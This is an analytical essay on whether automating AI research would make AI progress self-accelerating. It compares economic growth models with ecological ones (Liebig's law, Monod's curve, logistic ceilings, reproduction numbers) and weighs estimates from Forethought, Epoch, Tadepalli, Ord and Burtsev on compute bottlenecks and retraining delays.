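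The skills that speed up AI research may also not be the ones that matter elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. Only the narrow ones belong to the core loop, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities do not, if each further gain in efficiency improves them less. This seems most likely where results are hard to check or useful data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, than across a broad range of work, though they also think narrow progress could spill over into other areas.

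### A threshold of 15 per cent

To find out whether the core loop is strong enough today, Cunningham and colleagues combine all research inputs into a single quantity, research effort. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

λ/β × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of A on capabilities) > 1

where both effects are elasticities.

They set λ/β at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it just as much. One point therefore corresponds to roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. With λ/β at 1, the loop can keep accelerating only if each extra point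 raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, while 15 per cent would have made them more than nine times as productive.

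Cunningham and colleagues think that even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and a faster engineer speeds up only the part of research that depends on labour. But they also believe that the gain per point is rising, which an average over 16 points can hide. Gains of 4 per cent for each of the first eight points and 14 per cent for each of the last eight would also multiply to about four. In that case, the latest models would be almost at the threshold.

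The threshold is just as uncertain, because it is inversely proportional to λ/β. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled each year, λ/β would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, which is below the estimated gain. But inputs may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grew faster but progress stayed the same, λ/β would be lower and the threshold higher.

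Spending offers a rough check that doesn't rely on engineers' self-reports. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in an input that takes a fifth of the budget raises research effort by about 0.2 per cent. An older study that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that one extra point on the index is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If the compute that runs them takes a fifth of the budget, a point would raise research effort by only 3 to 6 per cent. For a point to raise effort by 15 per cent, that compute would have to take at least half the budget. This check can't yet settle the matter because no company has published that share.

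The calibration rests on several other assumptions:

- Algorithmic efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. Otherwise dividing its growth by the growth of research effort doesn't give λ/β, and the loop itself might be what makes the growth unsteady.
- An extra unit of research effort has the same effect whether it comes from people, AI or experiments. This lets the authors apply a history of mostly human research to AI.
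- Better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. If they are not, the figure of 6.5 points may not apply to algorithms at all.

The most doubtful assumption is that algorithms and compute are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. They warn of an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only up to a limit set by the stock of training compute. Progress on fixed hardware would then stop at that limit, however capable the AI researchers became. They also offer an interpretation more favorable to the loop. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs, and might look for different ones if their compute stopped growing.

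### When AI pays for its own chips

Both λ/β and the 15 per cent threshold leave out the loop's second positive feedback, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen inside a single firm, long before AI has any visible effect on the whole economy. The company's AI can accelerate without better algorithms if more training compute raises capabilities and revenue enough to buy still more compute.

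When several stocks grow together, the outcome depends on their elasticities in combination. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for such networks. Growth explodes if the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns to research. One can test this by putting the elasticities in a table, or matrix, and finding its dominant eigenvalue, a number that measures the combined strength of all the loops. Growth accelerates if this number is above 1.

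The table below models a company with just two stocks, software and compute. The software row uses the slowing case from earlier, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, and the numbers in the compute row are invented. Each cell gives the percentage rise in the yearly additions to a stock.

| | If software rises by 1% | If compute rises by 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additions to software | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Additions to compute | 0.2% | 0.5% |

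Growth in software or compute alone would slow down, because 0.9 and 0.5 are both below 1. But if software rises by 1 per cent and compute by 0.366 per cent, additions to software rise by 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.366 = 1.046 per cent, and additions to compute by 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.366 = 0.383 per cent. Additions to each rise 1.046 times as much as the stock, a multiple called the dominant eigenvalue, so both growth rates increase. If a 1 per cent rise in software raised purchases of compute by 0.1 per cent instead of 0.2, the eigenvalue would be 0.98 and growth in the whole system would slow down.

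Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can therefore accelerate together. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The result also depends on the assumption that software research is already fully automated, which Cunningham and colleagues' calibration leaves in doubt.

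Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement, and they don't account for how fast each loop runs. The loops with the best odds are probably the slowest, because a company can install better software on its chips in a day but has to wait years for a new chip factory.

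## When one scarce input sets the pace

In the models of a software intelligence explosion, AI labour multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed. The outcome then depends on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Agricultural scientists have asked a similar question about plants since the 1840s, with nitrogen and phosphorus in place of labour and chips.

### Liebig's law and Monod's curve

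According to the law of the minimum, which the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised, a plant's growth depends only on the nutrient that is scarcest relative to its needs. Suppose a plant needs two units of nitrogen for each unit of phosphorus, and its soil supplies ten units of nitrogen and three of phosphorus. The plant can use only six units of nitrogen, so phosphorus limits its growth. A fourth unit of phosphorus would raise growth by a third and a fifth would add the same amount, but a sixth would add nothing because nitrogen would then be the limiting nutrient. The law is often illustrated with a barrel whose staves are of unequal length, which holds water only up to the top of the shortest stave.

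In the 1940s the French biologist Jacques Monod described a more gradual pattern in microbes that grow on one scarce nutrient:

growth rate = maximum growth rate × S/(S + h)

S is the concentration of the nutrient, and h is the concentration at which growth reaches half its maximum. Growth reaches 75 per cent of the maximum at 3h, 90 per cent at 9h and 99 per cent at 99h. Monod's curve has a ceiling, as Liebig's law does, but each extra unit of the nutrient adds less growth than the one before.

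Biologists usually explain the curve by a single bottleneck in the cell, such as the process that carries the nutrient inside. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama (2025), in *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws*, point out that real growth curves often depart from Monod's equation, but in all of them extra nutrient speeds up growth by less and less. They prove that this pattern follows whenever a cell divides its limited resources to grow as fast as possible. As one nutrient becomes plentiful, the cell runs short of other things one after another, such as protein or membrane area. The slowdown then has several causes, and relieving one helps only until another limits growth.

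A scarce nutrient can limit a culture's total growth as well as its growth rate. *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures* (Monod, 1949) reproduces data in which bacteria given 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 milligrams of acetate per millilitre grew by 0.18, 0.36, 0.70 and 1.12 milligrams. Doubling the acetate roughly doubled the growth, because growth stopped when the acetate ran out. Chips, unlike acetate, are not used up by an experiment, so a fixed stock of them limits how much research a company can do in a month but not how much it can ever do.

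### Adding two nutrients at once

Ecologists can test Liebig's law with four plots. They leave the first untreated, add nitrogen to the second, phosphorus to the third and both to the fourth. If only one nutrient can limit growth at a time, adding nitrogen alone and adding phosphorus alone can't both increase it.

*Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers* (Elser, Bracken and colleagues, 2007) pooled 653 nutrient-addition experiments in fresh water, 243 in the sea and 173 on land. In all three settings, adding both nutrients raised growth by more, on average, than adding either alone. Each nutrient also raised average growth by itself, with about equal effects in fresh water and on land and a larger effect from nitrogen in the sea. These averages can't show whether Liebig's law is right, because some lakes might be short only of nitrogen and others only of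 phosphorus.

Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, therefore classified each of the 641 experiments that included all four treatments separately. They counted a treatment as effective if it raised plant or algal biomass by at least 38.5 per cent.

| Response | Experiments | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rises only if both nutrients are added | 114 | 18% |
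| Each nutrient raises growth by itself | 65 | 10% |
| One raises growth by itself, and the other helps only after it | 141 | 22% |
| Only one nutrient helps | 95 | 15% |
| Some kind of negative response | 95 | 15% |
| No response | 131 | 20% |

In 54 per cent of the experiments, adding both nutrients raised biomass by more than the two separate gains combined. Much of this is compatible with Liebig's law. In the third row, the first nutrient relieves one shortage and exposes the next, as the law predicts. The first row also fits if both nutrients were equally scarce.

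Harpole and colleagues define co-limitation as either of the first two rows, 28 per cent of the experiments, and conclude that Liebig's law fails in at least one case in four. This slightly overstates the case against the law, because only the second row contradicts it outright. The share also depends on the threshold, and fell from about 40 to 25 per cent as they raised the threshold from 5 per cent to more than 200 per cent.

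The negative responses are a warning about unbalanced growth. In 59 experiments, one nutrient alone reduced biomass, but adding both reversed the loss.

### Strict rules for plants, smooth curves for fields

A lake may contain some species that are short of nitrogen and others that are short of phosphorus. Adding either nutrient would then raise total growth, even if every species obeyed Liebig's law. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus* (Spijkerman, de Castro and Gaedke, 2011) reports the same effect in a single species of alga. A model in which carbon dioxide and phosphorus limited the alga at once fitted the measurements better than Liebig's law did.

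The law has done better with crops. In *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response*, Grimm, Paris and Williams compared it with smooth curves on five sets of data. The law fit better for wheat, corn and cotton, and the test was inconclusive for silage and sugar beets. Yet economists usually describe the yields of whole farms with smooth curves, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another.

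Berck and Helfand (1990), in *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions*, showed that both descriptions can be right. Suppose each plant's growth equals its units of nitrogen or its units of water, whichever is smaller, and every plant in two fields gets the same amount of nitrogen. Each plant in the first field gets one unit of water. Water in the second field also averages one unit per plant, but it varies from zero to two units, with every amount equally common.

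| Nitrogen per plant | Average growth, even water | Average growth, uneven water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As nitrogen is added, growth in the even field rises in a straight line and then abruptly stops rising, while growth in the uneven field levels off gradually because the driest plants stop responding to nitrogen first. Berck and Helfand prove that a wider spread of water around the same average can never raise the yield.

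An AI company might resemble the uneven field. If some of its projects are short of chips and others are short of researchers, total output will respond smoothly to both inputs, even if no single project can replace one with the other. But growth in both fields still stops at one unit per plant, the average amount of water. A company faces a similar limit if all its projects need chips in the same proportion. It can escape that limit only if some useful projects need hardly any chips.

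### One formula for both curves

Economists have a formula that contains Liebig's law and Monod's curve as special cases. Let E be experiment compute and X be AI labour, in units that make today's amount of each equal to 1. If the two inputs have equal weights, research output is

R = [½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches 0, the formula turns into R = min(E, X), which is Liebig's law. At σ = 0.5 it simplifies to

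R = 2EX/(E + X)

With E fixed, this is Monod's curve with AI labour in place of the nutrient. The maximum is 2E, and output reaches half the maximum when X equals E. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes R = √(EX), which has no ceiling.

For any σ between 0 and 1, the term with X in it vanishes as AI labour grows without limit. This leaves a maximum output of

R = E × 2^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives research output as a multiple of today's, with experiment compute fixed.

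| σ | 10 times the AI labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Liebig) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Monod) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

The last three rows would be hard to tell apart after a tenfold increase in AI labour, although their ceilings are 5.7, 32 and infinity. Ecologists have the same difficulty estimating a carrying capacity from a population still far below it.

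The ceilings also depend on giving the inputs equal weights, but each input's weight should match its share of an efficiently divided budget. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that compute takes about two thirds of research spending. Giving experiment compute a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83.

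### Capped research still makes progress

Algorithmic efficiency, A, keeps growing even when research output is capped, but its percentage growth rate falls over time. In Jones's equation, capped research has the same effect as a human staff of constant size, so A^β rises by the same amount each month. If β is 0.5, A eventually grows with the square of time.

Suppose a human staff would need six months for the next doubling of A, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and AI labour suddenly lifts research output to the ceiling of 5.7 times the staff's own. Progress becomes 2.8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes 2.1 months. Each doubling then takes 41 per cent longer than the last. The first three improve A eightfold in about nine months, but the fourth takes six months again.

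With a ceiling of 32, progress becomes eight times as fast, and the first doubling takes about three weeks. The first six doublings improve A 64-fold in a little over a year, and the seventh takes six months.

These values give λ/β = 1.2, which would produce a software intelligence explosion if labour were the only input. With E fixed and σ below 1, no explosion occurs, however high λ/β is. Research output can't keep rising, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas eventually slows progress.

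### Does AI research resemble manufacturing?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has used this reasoning to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and responds to the argument. Epoch concedes that nobody has a good estimate of σ for experiments and insight in AI research, so it borrows Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch says that a value this low would end the explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought was unsure where the tenfold figure came from, but the example above gives a similar figure, an eightfold burst.

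Forethought accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but expects this to happen late. Economists' estimates of σ in other fields run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With unlimited labour, an AI company could stop failing experiments early, design better ones, run smaller ones and optimise all its software, whereas a washing-machine factory has far less scope for such improvements. Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1.

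These judgements about ceilings come from conversations with AI researchers and from thinking through what abundant labour could do, so they are a reason to doubt the manufacturing figure more than a measurement. The objections to the figure itself are firmer. Economists have typically estimated σ where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates also tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever has become abundant. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

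"Late" is relative here. Forethought says that values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar predictions while AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. But in the table, research output at 1,000 times the labour is 10 times today's if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if σ is 1. That threefold difference is not negligible, though it is much smaller than the sixteenfold difference at 100,000 times the labour.

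The history of AI also counts against a low σ. From 2012 to 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by only three or four. If σ is 0.71 and the two inputs are in balance now, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research output by only about 1 per cent, which is hard to believe. A low σ also implies that the share of companies' budgets spent on compute should shrink as chips get cheaper, but it has not shrunk.

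A defender of the bottleneck can answer that the scarce input is large experiments, not compute in general. If a researcher can learn whether an idea works at full scale only from an experiment that uses at least 1 per cent as much compute as the largest training run, each such experiment needs more compute as training runs grow. Forethought reports that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of these experiments has fallen over the past ten years. The eight orders of magnitude don't affect this version of the argument.

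Forethought replies that if large experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over those ten years. This is good evidence that they have not been a hard limit so far, but weaker evidence that they won't become one. At σ = 0.71, ten times the labour per experiment still raises output 2.4-fold, so a laboratory could keep advancing for years without any obvious sign of a bottleneck. The next hundredfold increase in labour would only double its output.

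### Getting more from each experiment

Improving researchers may have a different effect from adding more of them. Economists' estimates describe what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same kind, but automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best rather than its median one. Good researchers know which experiments to skip. If better choices make each experiment twice as informative, the effect is the same as doubling E, which doubles the ceiling on research output.

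Better algorithms could have a similar effect because, as Forethought points out, they let the same chips run more experiments. A population in Cohen's model likewise raises its own carrying capacity, and in both cases the outcome depends on how quickly capacity rises.

Suppose AI labour is so abundant that research output depends only on this useful supply, and let the supply rise by φ per cent for every 1 per cent rise in A. Research output is then proportional to A^φ, and the proportional growth rate of A becomes proportional to

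A^(λφ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λφ exceeds β. If φ is 0, progress slows as soon as output reaches its ceiling. If φ is 1, the condition is λ/β > 1, the same as without the bottleneck. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, φ has to be above 0.83. That is hard to achieve for large experiments, because they grow along with the models they are meant to improve, and some algorithms show their benefits only at large scale.

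Much of the argument between Epoch and Forethought is therefore about φ, although both state it in terms of σ. Whitfill and Wu's direct estimates of σ for AI research don't resolve it, because they range from no substitution, if compute means large experiments, to easy substitution, if it means all research compute. Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

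### Two kinds of progress, and the slower one governs

A company can run short of people who can do the tasks that AI can't, as well as chips, and Tadepalli models this shortage of people. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and so divides research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues do.

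AI then improves in both capability and efficiency. Capability, in Tadepalli's sense, is the share of research tasks the AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Getting better at a task it can already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back. Let H be the share of tasks that only people can do. Unlimited AI labour then multiplies the research output of a fixed human staff by at most

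(1/H)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how easily one task replaces another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The maximum is then about 5.9-fold if people must do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they must do a tenth.

If only capability improves, the company has the same amount of AI labour to spread over more tasks. A company with 1,000 researchers and AI labour worth another 1,000 can never produce more research than 2,000 researchers would, even if AI can do nearly everything.

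A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Tadepalli measures each by its returns, or doublings per doubling of cumulative research. Efficiency returns correspond to λ/β, but for running models instead of training them. Capability returns count doublings of the maximum that the human tasks impose. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, so the outcome depends on the lower one. The result looks like Liebig's law applied to rates of improvement, even though the tasks can partly replace one another.

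Tadepalli combines four published measures to estimate that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Together with σ = 0.61, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

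All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them at random from ranges based on published evidence.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI development. The finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws.

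The efficiency estimate still depends heavily on how its sources are weighted. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on one science test, which alone would give returns of about 1.4. Another source, which counts only the algorithmic gains that don't depend on a model's scale, would give about 0.1. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

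The estimate of capability returns has more room for error, but it depends on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Fitting the data from one hour upwards, instead of from four hours, lowers the estimate to about 1.4. Assuming that tasks can't replace one another at all has the same effect, and making both changes lowers the estimate to about 0.5.

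The most important omission in Tadepalli's model is the compute needed for experiments, since all the compute in the model runs AI researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the model as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, not a full account of compute. The model also treats AI's ability to choose research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

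Counting experiment compute as a research input lowers the historical estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, because inputs then grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Tadepalli includes this faster input growth only as the upper end of a range. If experiments are also essential to research, a third condition for an explosion is that the useful supply of experiments grows fast enough on a fixed stock of chips. The slowest of the three would then set the pace, so AI that was cheap to run and able to do almost every research task could still spend most of its time waiting for results.

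## Where the ecological and economic models differ: ceilings and delays

Economists and ecologists both model growth that slows as a system gets larger, but of their standard equations, only the ecological one has growth stop. A logistic population stops growing at its carrying capacity, K, whereas in Jones's equation with a constant research staff, the proportional growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. The table compares two systems that start at size 1, with each growth rate given as a percentage of its starting value.

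| Size | Power law, β = 0.5 | Logistic, K = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 500 | 4.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | never reached |

The logistic system has the higher percentage until it reaches 97 per cent of its carrying capacity, K, so early slowing is a poor guide to whether a ceiling exists.

Ord argues that economists' models lack a ceiling only because a power law is so simple, and that more flexible equations can easily have one. He adds a ceiling by subtracting a damping term that starts tiny and eventually cancels growth, as in the logistic equation. The damping could come from running out of room for improvement. It could also come from the strain of a system's growing size or complexity, which might stop progress well before the system was close to perfect.

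### Ideas last, but running copies do not

The ecological equation also describes a population of animals, whereas Jones's describes a stock of ideas. A herd at its carrying capacity still loses animals every year and needs grass every day. Jones's equation has no term for losses, because a company that has found a better training method can keep it for the cost of storing a file. Trammell points out that a second copy of a blueprint adds no value, whereas a second deer adds as much to a herd as the first.

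Researchers can also find each idea only once. Tadepalli gives examples of easy gains that they have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. In this respect undiscovered ideas are less like a pasture, which grows back, than like the sugar in a sealed flask of yeast. But the yeast dies off when the sugar runs out, while the ideas already discovered remain. (The ecological half of these comparisons is not Trammell's or Tadepalli's.)

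Running copies of an AI are much more like animals, because each one needs chips and power to keep running. In Ord's equation, the number of AI researchers is CA, the available compute (C) multiplied by how efficiently each researcher uses it (A). An ecologist could read CA as a carrying capacity, K, though Ord does not. On that reading, the equation assumes that the population is always at its ceiling. This is reasonable, because a company can copy a finished model far faster than it can build chips or find better algorithms. The number of AI researchers would therefore follow K as it rises with A, rather than approach K along an S-shaped curve as a deer population does.

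In a power cut, the number of running copies would collapse, but A would stay the same. The copies could return as soon as the power did, whereas a herd that loses most of its animals needs years to recover.

### Why the length of a trip matters

Most of these equations treat growth as continuous, but the self-improvement loop works in steps. Ord therefore models it as a series of trips around the loop, each with its own generation time and gain in capability. He proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

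Ord describes a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff that meets both conditions. In it, AI takes over the work of making chips faster, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

If the generation times shrink more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total grows without limit and there is no singularity, however large the gains. This is true even of Ord's example, a loop that multiplies A by 2^A on every trip. But if the times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01 for the nth trip, there is a singularity even when the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

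In a continuous model, λ/β above 1 produces a singularity. If every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, the same returns produce growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

Trammell gives a reason to expect a minimum generation time. Some computations in any experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. Neither Trammell nor Ord measures the minimum, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

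Rough numbers can illustrate the phases of growth that Ord expects. Suppose each trip raises A by 10 per cent, the first trip takes three months, and each later trip takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one week.

- At the pace of the first trip, A grows exponentially, by 46 per cent a year.
- As the trips get shorter, A grows faster than exponentially. After 25 trips and 28 months it has risen about elevenfold.
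- Once trips take a week, growth is exponential again, but A now rises 142-fold a year.
- If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, A comes close to it a little over two years later, and the curve flattens like a logistic.

Without the one-week minimum, A would become infinite in month 30, two months after it had grown elevenfold. Almost all the growth in a singularity comes at the end, when a minimum generation time matters most.

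### Training the successor

Training is one of the slower steps in a trip around the loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. If research kept accelerating while training still took three months, training would soon account for most of the generation time.

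Forethought replies that when training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. On Forethought's central assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time takes one more doubling, so the pace doubles after six. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows the fastest explosions most, because in an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the company now needs two.

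The 20 per cent figure assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. The delay is much longer if AI suddenly takes over all the research while training still takes months. Forethought's simple simulations give the number of months from that point until capability becomes infinite:

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
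| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less. It could still finish that quickly if companies made large gains without retraining, for example through better prompts and tools or more efficient ways to run a finished model.

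The weak point of this argument is how far training time can shrink. Seven halvings would reduce a 90-day run to 17 hours, and ten would reduce it to about two. Halving the computation halves the time only if the work still divides well among the chips, and Forethought concedes that retraining could otherwise cause a much longer delay. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end any singular growth early.

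### A reproduction number for improvements

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each patient infects. The outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for advances in AI:

reproduction number = research gain × share that gets through / hardening

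The research gain is how much an advance in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Only a share of this gain reaches the next model because, for example, human reviewers may be too slow or experiments may fail. Hardening is how much the same advance lowers productivity by using up the easier improvements. If the gain is 3, half of it reaches the next model and hardening is 1.2, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. Because this is above 1, a small extra advance leads to larger ones in later development cycles.

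The reproduction number does not depend on how fast research is going, because extra staff or chips speed up the gain and the hardening equally. A company can therefore make rapid progress with a number below 1, and progress with a number just above 1 may look ordinary at first. Companies that learn from one another can also cross the threshold of 1 together. If two companies each have an internal number of 0.7 and each gets another 0.4 from the other's advances, their joint number is 1.1.

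Burtsev assumes that every research paradigm, or general approach to building AI, has an effective capability limit, and that hardening rises without bound as capability approaches it. The reproduction number must then fall below 1 before capability reaches the limit, so self-amplification can be strong but must be temporary.

In Burtsev's scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence, lies halfway to the limit, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies 80 per cent of the way. Without feedback, AGI would arrive in 24 years, which roughly matches expert surveys. He chose the other values to illustrate different patterns, so the dates are not forecasts. The peaks and end points below follow from his formulas.

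| Research gain | Peak reproduction number | Self-amplification ends at this share of the limit | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | never starts | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | never starts | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 30% | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 67% | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 87% | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even a research gain of 0.5, which never comes near the threshold, makes ASI arrive 22 years earlier. With a gain of 3, self-amplification is weak and ends long before AGI, but its effects last because nothing undoes the progress. Stronger feedback makes AI approach the limit faster but doesn't move the limit.

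A new paradigm can raise the limit. In the scenario with a gain of 3, the reproduction number has fallen to 0.3 by the time capability is 80 per cent of the way to the limit. If a discovery then raised the limit by half, the reproduction number would rise to 1.05 and self-amplification would resume. AI could progress in bursts separated by slower periods, much like the population model in which carrying capacity changes after a delay.

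Hardware can delay the use of AI that already exists as software. Burtsev supposes that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year. In the scenario with a gain of 3, hardware causes no delay if the compute available when AGI's software is ready is eight times what AGI needs. If it is twice what AGI needs, his formulas imply that AGI arrives on time but ASI comes about four years late. If it is three quarters of what AGI needs, AGI is about a year late. The reproduction number is the same in all these scenarios, but Burtsev notes that compute can also affect the number, by strengthening the research gain or helping more of that gain get through.

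### The same delay in opposite loops

In Burtsev's model, the length of the development cycle limits the speed of self-amplification. However quickly a company does its research, a small extra advance can grow each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the advance can at most quadruple in a year.

A delay in a negative feedback has a different effect, as Hutchinson's version of the logistic equation shows. The two can be compared by putting the same six-month delay into a simple positive loop, although neither Ord nor Burtsev makes this comparison. Let growth depend on the size of the system six months ago:

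dA/dt = kA(t − τ)

With k = 2 a year and no delay, A grows at a proportional rate of 2 a year. The six-month delay reduces this to 1.13. With the delay, quadrupling k only about doubles the growth rate, to 2.4.

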